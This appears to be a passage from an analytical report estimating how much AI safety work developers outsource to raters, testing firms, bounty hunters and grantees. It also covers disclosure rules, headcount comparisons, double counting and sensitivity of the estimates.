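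The EU's sustainability reporting standards come closer than any other general company law to requiring a count of outside workers. The 2023 version requires large companies to report the number of "non-employees" in their own workforce, either as a headcount or as full-time equivalents. The category covers self-employed people who work for the company and staff supplied by employment agencies. A developer's total could therefore include a freelance virologist who tests its models, but Google's total probably would not include GlobalLogic's raters, because GlobalLogic is a technology services firm, not an employment agency. The standards treat a supplier's employees as "workers in the value chain". A company must describe these workers' conditions if the effects on them are material, but it does not have to count them. The EU has since reduced the number of companies that have to report.

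The table compares these rules with the EU's requirement for content moderators.

| Rule | Names of outside firms | Number of outside people | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | In evaluators' reports to the AI Office, where confidentiality allows | Not specifically | Not specifically |
| California, SB 53 | Not specifically; only the extent of third-party involvement | No | No |
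| New York, RAISE Act | Much as in California | No | No |
| California, AB 1405 as introduced | Auditors would register | No | No |
| SEC rule on human capital | No | No; employees only | No |
| EU sustainability standards, 2023 version | No | Freelancers and agency staff only | FTE allowed instead of headcount |
| EU Digital Services Act, for content moderators | No | Yes, by language | No |

### Content moderators as a precedent

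The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Twice a year, these platforms must publish the "human resources" they dedicate to content moderation, broken down by the official languages of EU countries. They must also describe the moderators' qualifications, training and support. The wording isn't limited to employees, which matters because platforms buy much of their moderation from outsourcing firms, some of which also supply AI developers.

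The first reports, in late 2023, made it possible to compare companies' moderator numbers for the first time. X, formerly Twitter, reported 2,294 moderators for the EU, compared with 6,125 at TikTok and 16,974 at YouTube. X had 52 moderators for French, while TikTok had 687. X's next report showed that it had cut its moderators by almost 20% and covered seven EU languages, down from 11. The European Commission cited both changes in May 2024 when it demanded information from X about its moderation. When companies repeat a count in the same form, regulators can use it to ask specific questions, even if the absolute numbers are rough.

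The counts of moderators by language are rough. A moderator who works in both German and Dutch belongs under both languages, so adding the languages together can count one person twice. English-speaking moderators are harder to count because they may handle posts from the whole world, and a platform has to decide how many of them to attribute to the EU. Someone who reviews images may not need any particular language. Platforms also differ in size and in how much they leave to software, so more moderators do not necessarily mean better moderation.

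As with raters, a headcount doesn't show how long people work. The Commission has since issued standard templates that make the reports easier to compare, but the law's basic requirement still covers people and languages, not hours.

AI developers could count workers they do not employ, as the platforms have done with outsourced moderators. Those moderators also sign confidentiality agreements, often work for subcontractors and move between projects. Rating is harder to classify because a moderator does moderation all day, whereas a rater may move from a question about cooking to one about explosives. A developer would need to record which tasks concern harm, and it is well placed to do so because it writes the instructions for them.

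### How the link to the developer disappears

Confidentiality usually works through a chain of agreements. The developer's contract forbids the vendor to name the developer or describe the work, and the vendor imposes the same duty on its subcontractors and workers. The task software identifies the project by a code name, such as Project Lily for ChatGPT reviews, and the payslip comes from the vendor, a staffing firm or a payment company. A worker may therefore have complete records of hours and pay but nothing that connects the work to a developer.

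Code names also make it hard to combine records reliably. If a developer sends the same project to two vendors and each gives it a different name, workers' profiles and forum posts would seem to describe two projects. Two projects could also be mistaken for one if a vendor uses the same name for similar work for two clients. An estimator who has only the names can't tell which has happened, but the developer's purchase records would show it.

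Workers sometimes identify a client from the style of a chatbot's answers, a logo left in by mistake, or a leaked document. These clues justify further enquiry but are too weak a basis for attributing thousands of hours of work to a particular developer. A rater who recognises a model's answers may be working for that model's developer or for a rival comparing its own model with it.

The law limits such agreements, but in the United States it protects contract workers less than employees. Federal labour law protects most private-sector employees who discuss pay and working conditions with each other, but not independent contractors. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only developers' employees with responsibility for serious safety risks, so they would not cover a contract evaluator, even one who knew as much about a dangerous model as those employees.

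EU whistleblower law is broader, covering self-employed people and anyone who works under the supervision of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. The AI Act extends it to reports of breaches of that act. A rater in Germany could therefore be protected when reporting a breach by a developer several steps up the contracting chain. But keeping the size of a rating workforce secret is not a breach, so the law does not protect workers for reporting it.

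### Security, trade secrets and marketing

The range for Mercor's safety work is so wide mainly because outsiders do not know what its raters do. A developer could remove most of that uncertainty by publishing a figure from its own and its vendors' records. Regulators could then see how many people handle disturbing material, and investors could see how far a company relies on workers it does not employ. These benefits would have to be weighed against the harm from publication.

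Security is a good reason to withhold people's names. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warns investors that someone could take a job there under a false identity to reach confidential information, and that outsiders could pressure employees to share it. An outside tester with access to a model without its safeguards could also be a target. A list of biosecurity testers would help an attacker choose whom to approach.

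An attacker would learn very little from a yearly total, such as the fact that 90 people tested a developer's models, provided that the developer merges small groups. Developers already name many of their evaluation firms in system cards, so they can hardly argue that publishing the firms' combined hours would add much danger.

Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to disclosure for raters. If a developer reported a sudden rise in hours from chemists, competitors could guess what its next model would do well. They could also try to hire away a good vendor. A total for all rating, published some months after the year ends, would reveal much less, but it would still show rivals roughly how much human labour a developer uses, which some companies would consider valuable. SB 53 offers a workable compromise. It lets a developer remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes,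 but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A developer that would not publish its vendors' names could give them to a regulator, who could remove duplicates across the industry.

The risk that developers will use headcount as marketing is harder to remove. A developer that wants to look careful could advertise a large crowd of volunteers, like the one at DEF CON, as outside testers even if each gave only an hour. A developer that wants to look efficient has a reason to play down its outside workers, who don't count as employees and so don't lower its revenue per employee. Reporting hours would show how little time the volunteers gave. But if the public came to treat a large total as a sign of safety, companies would have a reason to buy many hours of cheap, routine checking when a week with a good red team would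 find more.

On balance, there is a strong case for publishing yearly totals but only a weak one for publishing individual names. Totals would be most useful alongside a description of what the work found, because they measure only the labour that went in, and readers also need to know whether the testing was good.

### A minimal disclosure table

A useful table needs only enough detail for readers to apply their own definition of safety work. The figures here cover one calendar year for an invented developer.

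| Channel | People | All hours | Severe-risk hours | Other safety hours | Harm hours in mixed work | Outside organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating vendors | 6,000 | 2,400,000 | 0 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 5 |
| Paid red-team and evaluation firms | 90 | 16,000 | 12,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 9 |
| Paid individual testers and bounty hunters | 400 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 7,000 | 0 | None |
| Grants and fellowships paid by the developer | 60 | 70,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 0 | 8 |
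| Testing under unpaid access agreements | 20 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

"Severe-risk" and "other safety" hours come from assignments that are wholly safety work, and "mixed" hours from the part of ordinary rating that concerns harm. The narrow definition takes the severe-risk hours the developer paid for:

12,000 + 3,000 + 20,000 = 35,000 hours, or 17.5 FTE

The middle definition adds the other safety hours and the unpaid testing:

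35,000 + 91,000 + 3,000 = 129,000 hours, or 64.5 FTE

Including harm-related rating brings the total to 209,000 hours, or 104.5 FTE. A complete broad total would also include work that others funded without any agreement with the developer, which the developer may not know about.

The developer should add three notes to the table. The first should explain how it measured harm hours in mixed work, for example by labelling tasks or checking a random sample. The second should state which hours are estimates, since few operators of bounty programmes know how long unsuccessful hunters spent. The third should give the hours its own employees spent on rating and testing, so that moving a team from a vendor to the payroll doesn't look like a cut in safety work.

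The figures would be easiest to collect if developers required vendors to report them as part of their contracts. Google, for example, could require GlobalLogic to count each worker once, including subcontractors' workers, and report only the totals. For work paid by the task, the vendor could estimate hours by multiplying the number of tasks by the average time recorded in its software, then use a small survey to correct for workers who switch the timer off. An outside auditor could check a sample of the totals against invoices and timesheets without publishing those records.

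The table leaves out spending, which is commercially sensitive and less useful once the hours are available. When developers share an evaluator's tests, adding up their tables would count the same work more than once. To avoid this, a regulator would need the organisations' names and an agreed rule for dividing shared work, such as an even split.

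## Adding up the parts and comparing them with in-house staff

A total for outsourced safety work is easier to interpret alongside the number of safety staff developers employ directly. Developers do not publish that number either, but two outsiders have estimated it. Stephen McAleese counted staff at safety organisations in 2025, and the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson commissioned a search for safety staff at four developers in 2026. For the companies both estimates cover, Olson's is about four times as large.

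### McAleese's count of safety organisations

McAleese wrote *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) to measure how fast the AI safety field was growing. He listed the organisations he knew of and estimated the FTE at each. To do this, he looked at the organisation's team page, LinkedIn, its output and the people associated with it, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess". For Google DeepMind and other large developers, he also used published research agendas. He counted teams working full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of how a model works internally.

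He estimated about 600 FTE in technical safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. His 2022 figures were 300 and 100. The rows of his technical table add up to 629 FTE, not the 645 printed beneath it. Removing three organisations that had closed brings the sum of the rows down to 604.

The combined figure of 1,100 mostly counts people who work outside the AI developers, so dividing an outsourced total by it would not compare outsourced work with in-house staff. The technical table gives Anthropic 40 FTE, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, which add up to 90, or 15% of the table's total of 604. The non-technical table adds ten each for OpenAI and DeepMind and none for Anthropic. Most of the other entries are university groups, non-profits and small companies. Four outside testers, AISI, METR, Apollo Research and Gray Swan, account for 103 technical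 FTE. McAleese lists no rating vendors.

In the comments, one reader thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, and another was surprised that the figures for DeepMind and Anthropic were so small. McAleese agreed that he might be underestimating companies that had grown quickly. A count of organisations also tends to miss people who study safety in ordinary computer science departments.

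Part-time safety work could matter more. McAleese acknowledged that many employees who sometimes work on safety could add significantly to a developer's total. If 2,000 employees each spent 5% of their time on safety, they would contribute 100 FTE, more than his figure for all the developers combined.

One commenter pointed out that McAleese's figures for past years kept rising. In 2022 he estimated that the technical field had fewer than 50 people in 2016, but his new graph showed more than 100 for that year. The commenter suggested that he kept discovering people who had been working on safety for years, and that the 2025 figure might therefore be 50–100% too low. McAleese replied that he had added organisations, which supports the commenter's explanation, but also that he had changed his model. In the old model, each organisation started with one FTE and grew. In the new one, each has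 its present staff from the year it was founded, so DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety FTE in 2010. Part of the increase in the past figures comes from this assumption, so the increase does not show that the 2025 figure is too low by the same proportion.

### Olson's estimate and the gap between the counts

After the developers declined to provide figures, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. The full column, reprinted in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, counts 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI combined, or about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

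The column gives a separate figure only for Anthropic (119). Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*, puts about 200 of the 373 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, but the reprint does not confirm either number. If both are right, that leaves about 50 people for DeepMind.

| Developer | McAleese, technical FTE, 2025 | Olson, people, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 119 |
| OpenAI | 15 | About 200, according to Mentat |
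| Google DeepMind | 30 | About 50, by subtraction |
| xAI | Not listed | Two or three, according to Mentat |

Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. McAleese looked for research teams, while Glass.ai also included people who keep AI tools secure or protect users' mental health. An engineer who builds a filter for conversations about self-harm would fit Glass.ai's description but might not belong to any team McAleese counted. This could help explain why the gap is so large for OpenAI, although it also depends on the least reliable figure in the table.

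Glass.ai also counted bug-bounty participants and safety fellows on temporary contracts. Both groups are outside labour, and it is doubtful that bounty hunters should be described as full-time safety staff. Hiring between the two dates explains some of the rest of the difference. Anthropic's total workforce grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026. At that rate, 40 safety FTE would have grown to about 66 in six months, still little more than half of 119.

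OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson the estimates were too low. Anthropic said safety was part of all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose main job is reducing risk. None of them offered a better figure, so outsiders can't check the objection, but it is plausible because a web search would miss employees who have no public profile or whose title doesn't mention safety. The 373 therefore wrongly counts some people as in-house staff and leaves out others who belong in the total.

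### Anthropic's headcount from its filing

Total headcount is easier to work out. When a company publishes its revenue per employee, dividing its revenue for the same period by that figure gives the number of employees. For Anthropic, that period is the 12 months to 30 September 2026.

ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as $33.242 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and $2.545 billion for the same months of 2025. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range* puts revenue for all of 2025 at about $4.6 billion, so revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was about $2.06 billion.

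$33.24 billion + $2.06 billion = $35.3 billion

$35.3 billion ÷ $6.6 million per employee = about 5,350 employees

The filing gives about 5,300 employees, and the small difference is because revenue per employee was slightly above $6.6 million. Using the wrong period would cause a much larger error. Multiplying third-quarter revenue of $17 billion by four and dividing by $6.6 million would give 10,300 employees, almost twice the real number.

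The same method gives 1,940 employees for September 2025. Mint's article on the filing gives revenue per employee at that time as $1.4 million. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports that revenue grew by about 1,200% over the year, so it must have started at about $2.7 billion. Working back from the 170% growth in headcount gives 1,960 employees. Anthropic had about 940 at the end of 2024.

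The 5,300 people include everyone from safety researchers to salespeople. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that sales and related jobs made up 31% of Anthropic's open roles in early March 2026, and research 12%. If Anthropic's staff had the same mix, about 1,640 of the 5,300 would work in sales and related jobs and 640 in research. Denain and Hutcheson note that vacancies are a poor guide to existing staff, because a team with many openings may be large or may not exist yet.

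Like any employee count, the figure leaves out raters who work for vendors. Denain and Hutcheson found no dedicated labelling jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepMind, but 27 open roles in human data at xAI. They infer that xAI prefers to keep this work in-house, while the other companies tend to outsource it or advertise it less openly.

### Removing double counting

Before adding the groups together, an estimator needs to know which sources could include the same people. In the matrix below, each row is a group of workers and each column is a source. "Use" marks the source that supplies the group's figure, and "overlap" marks a source that may include some of the same people or hours. Figures from an overlapping source can help check the result but should not be added to it.

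| Group | Vendor records | System cards and bounty reports | Grant and fellowship records | McAleese's tables | Olson's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters, including gig workers who red-team | Use | Overlap | | | |
| Staff of outside testing organisations | | Use | Overlap | Overlap | |
| Bounty hunters | | Use | | | Overlap |
| Fellows | | | Use | Overlap | Overlap |
| Other researchers with developer grants | | | Use for narrow and middle | Use for broad | |
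| Researchers with no developer funding | | | | Use for broad | |
| Developers' own safety staff | | | | Overlap | Use |

Apollo Research could be counted three times. McAleese lists it with 19 technical FTE, OpenAI names it as a tester of GPT-6 Astra, and the AI Safety Fund lists it as a grant recipient. If its work on Astra took 0.3 FTE and the grant paid for two researcher-years, adding the three records would give 21.3 FTE, although Apollo has only 19.

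Overlaps can also occur within one source. McAleese's technical table listed Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 FTE, until a commenter noticed. AISI appears in both the technical table, with 50 FTE, and the non-technical table, with 25. That is correct if the two figures describe different people or different parts of the same people's time.

When the size of an overlap is unknown, the estimator can still set limits. Anthropic's fellowship supplies an average of about 41 FTE, and Olson's estimate for the company is 119 people. The combined total is 119 people, 78 of them employees, if that estimate includes all 41 fellows, and 160 people, 119 of them employees, if it includes none.

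For a total in FTE, the matrix needs to show only the hours that appear in two records. A rater who works separate hours for Mercor and GlobalLogic would be double-counted only in a headcount.

### The combined estimate

This estimate covers one year of outside safety work for the four developers in Olson's column, at roughly 2026 levels. The sources do not fit this scope exactly, because Mercor's figures include work for other developers and the GlobalLogic headcount dates from spring 2025. The estimate leaves out Scale AI because the available revenue figure is for 2024, and Amazon's student challenge because Amazon is not one of the four companies.

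For raters, the broad definition uses the safety FTE already calculated for Mercor and GlobalLogic:

Low: 41 + 68 = 109 FTE

Middle: 207 + 204 = 411 FTE

High: 1,242 + 408 = 1,650 FTE

The high figure assumes that Mercor's workers earn $45 an hour, and the other two assume $90.

The middle definition counts rating only when the whole assignment concerns safety. Examples include Outlier's "adversarial probing" and the work of one Gemini rater who eventually saw only violent and sexual material. Nobody has measured what share of raters' safety work such assignments make up. The estimate assumes 0%, 20% and 50% in the low, middle and high cases, which gives 0, 82 and 825 FTE. It also assumes that no rating meets the narrow definition, because the accounts of raters' work do not mention whole assignments on severe risks.

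The estimate for testers assumes that each developer makes four releases a year and that each release gets as much outside testing as Astra. Scaling the assumptions for one release to 16 releases gives 3, 43 and 346 FTE. The high figure is hard to believe, because AISI, METR, Apollo and Gray Swan had only 103 technical FTE combined in McAleese's table, and they do other work too. The estimate uses 150 as its high figure instead, to allow for recent growth and for SecureBio and Irregular, which are not in the table.

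The low case for the narrow figure for testers is zero, because developers rarely report who pays for a test. The middle case is 22 FTE, which assumes that half of the 43 FTE is paid work on severe risks. The high case is 100 FTE, which leaves out AISI's 50 because the institute is publicly funded.

Bug bounties add 1, 7 or 70 FTE under the middle definition. These figures come from the invented examples for OpenAI's and Google's programmes, so they show only a possible scale. The narrow definition includes only paid reports on severe risks, which would add at most one FTE.

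For grants, researcher-years must be converted to FTE in a single year. The low case assumes that half of the Anthropic fellows' work is on safety, and the high case assumes that all of it is. Both cases spread the AI Safety Fund's December 2025 awards and OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project over two years. The low case also assumes that OpenAI's Fast Grants had ended and that its new fellowship was too small to matter, while the high case counts half of the Fast Grants' researcher-years and 20 OpenAI fellows.

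Low: 20.5 + 5 + 7.5 = 33 FTE

High: 41 + 16.5 + 25 + 33.5 + 6 = 122 FTE

The middle figure, 78, is halfway between them. For the narrow definition, the low and middle cases assume that half of this research concerns severe risks, and the high case assumes that all of it does.

The broad definition also includes safety research funded by others. Subtracting the developers' 90 FTE and the testing organisations' 103 from McAleese's 604 leaves 411 FTE, which happens to equal the middle estimate for raters. The middle case adds one year of growth at 21%, the annual rate McAleese fitted to his data, and reaches 497. The high case first doubles the 411, as the commenter's largest correction would require, and reaches 995 after the same growth. McAleese's table may already include grant-funded researchers, so the broad column adds only the fellowships from the grants estimate.

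Each cell gives the low, middle and high figures in FTE.

| Group | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 82 / 825 | 109 / 411 / 1,650 |
| Testing organisations | 0 / 22 / 100 | 3 / 43 / 150 | 3 / 43 / 150 |
| Bounty hunters | 0 / 0 / 1 | 1 / 7 / 70 | 1 / 7 / 70 |
| Developers' grants and fellowships | 17 / 39 / 122 | 33 / 78 / 122 | 21 / 34 / 47 (fellowships only) |
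| Other outside research | | | 411 / 497 / 995 |
| **Total** | **17 / 61 / 223** | **37 / 210 / 1,167** | **545 / 992 / 2,912** |

Adding all the low figures or all the high ones assumes that every error goes in the same direction. If errors in different rows are independent, a more reasonable upper limit is:

upper limit = middle total + √(sum of (high − middle)² for each row)

The lower limit subtracts the equivalent sum, calculated from the differences between the middle and low figures. The ranges become about 30 to 175 FTE for the narrow definition, 110 to 965 for the middle one and 675 to 2,330 for the broad one. They are not confidence intervals, because most of the low and high figures are judgements. The ranges also do not allow for missing vendors.

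### Outside labour per in-house worker

If each of the 373 people in Olson's estimate counts as one FTE, dividing the outsourced totals by 373 gives the following ratios.

| Definition | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Middle | 0.10 | 0.56 | 3.1 |
| Broad | 1.5 | 2.7 | 7.8 |

Under the middle definition, the middle estimate is a little over half an outside FTE for each in-house safety worker. The range is wide enough that outside labour could be a small supplement to developers' own teams or several times their size. Under the broad definition, outside labour exceeds in-house labour even in the low case, largely because the total includes independent research that no developer commissioned.

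The in-house figure should match the definition of the outside work. For the narrow definition, McAleese's technical count arguably fits better than Olson's, because it leaves out most staff who deal with everyday harms. His figures for OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic add up to 85 FTE; his table does not include xAI. With that total, the narrow ratio becomes 0.7 in the middle case and ranges from 0.2 to 2.6.

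Both in-house figures are too small under the broad definition. The outside total includes the few minutes a rater spends on a question about harm, but neither McAleese nor Olson counts similar minutes from employees who mostly do other work. A fair comparison would include them, which would lower the ratio of outside to in-house work.

Olson counts fellows as in-house staff, which has the opposite effect. If 41 of the 373 are Anthropic fellows, removing them lowers the in-house total to 332 and raises the ratio under the middle definition from 0.56 to 0.63.

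### Which inputs matter most

An estimator can test how much each assumption matters by changing one at a time and keeping the others at their middle values. Before any change, the estimate is 210 FTE under the middle definition and 992 FTE under the broad one.

| Input changed | Total under the middle definition | Total under the broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters' hours spent on safety | 150 to 334 | 690 to 1,610 |
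| Share of that work in wholly safety assignments | 128 to 334 | No change |
| Mercor's average pay, $45 instead of $90 | 252 | 1,199 |
| Time spent by testing organisations | 170 to 317 | 952 to 1,099 |
| Time spent by bounty hunters | 204 to 273 | 986 to 1,055 |
| Developers' grants and fellowships | 165 to 254 | 979 to 1,005 |
| Other outside research | Not included | 906 to 1,490 |

The broad total depends most on the share of raters' hours spent on safety. Under the middle definition, how that safety work is split between mixed assignments and those wholly about safety matters slightly more than the share itself. A survey of raters' tasks could measure both the share and the split if it also recorded which assignments deal only with harm. The narrow total excludes rating, so it depends about equally on how much severe-risk testing developers pay for and how much research they fund.

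Leaving out a vendor can change the totals as much as a wrong assumption. At $30 an hour and a 5% safety share, Scale AI's 2024 revenue would imply 530 safety FTE, more than Mercor and GlobalLogic combined. Including Scale AI would raise the broad total to 1,522. It would also raise the middle total to 316 if 20% of the work came from assignments devoted entirely to safety.

The in-house figure affects the ratio more than any input in the table does. Using McAleese's 85 instead of Olson's 373 multiplies every ratio by 4.4, while changing any single outside input changes the middle total by at most a factor of 2.6.

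### Signs of a bad estimate

An estimate of outsourced safety work deserves suspicion if it has any of these faults:

- **It mixes people with FTE.** Dividing Mercor's 30,000 contractors by Olson's 373 gives 80 outside workers for each in-house one. With the middle estimate of Mercor's safety work, 207 FTE, the ratio is 0.55.
- **It assigns a vendor's worldwide total to one developer.** Mercor's 4,140 FTE would equal 78% of Anthropic's workforce, but Mercor also works for OpenAI and Google DeepMind.
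- **It combines figures from different years.** Anthropic's 40 safety FTE in 2025 are 0.8% of its 5,300 employees in September 2026, but about 2% of the roughly 1,950 it had a year earlier.
- **It does not define safety work.** The combined estimate here runs from 61 to 992 FTE between the narrow and broad definitions, even with middle values throughout. A total without a definition could mean either.
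- **It uses different definitions for outside and in-house staff.** Counting every rater who sees a harmful answer but only full-time safety researchers on the payroll will make outsourcing look much larger than it is.
- **It gives a precise number without showing the calculation.** Readers need the safety share and hourly pay to see whether a different guess would change the result.
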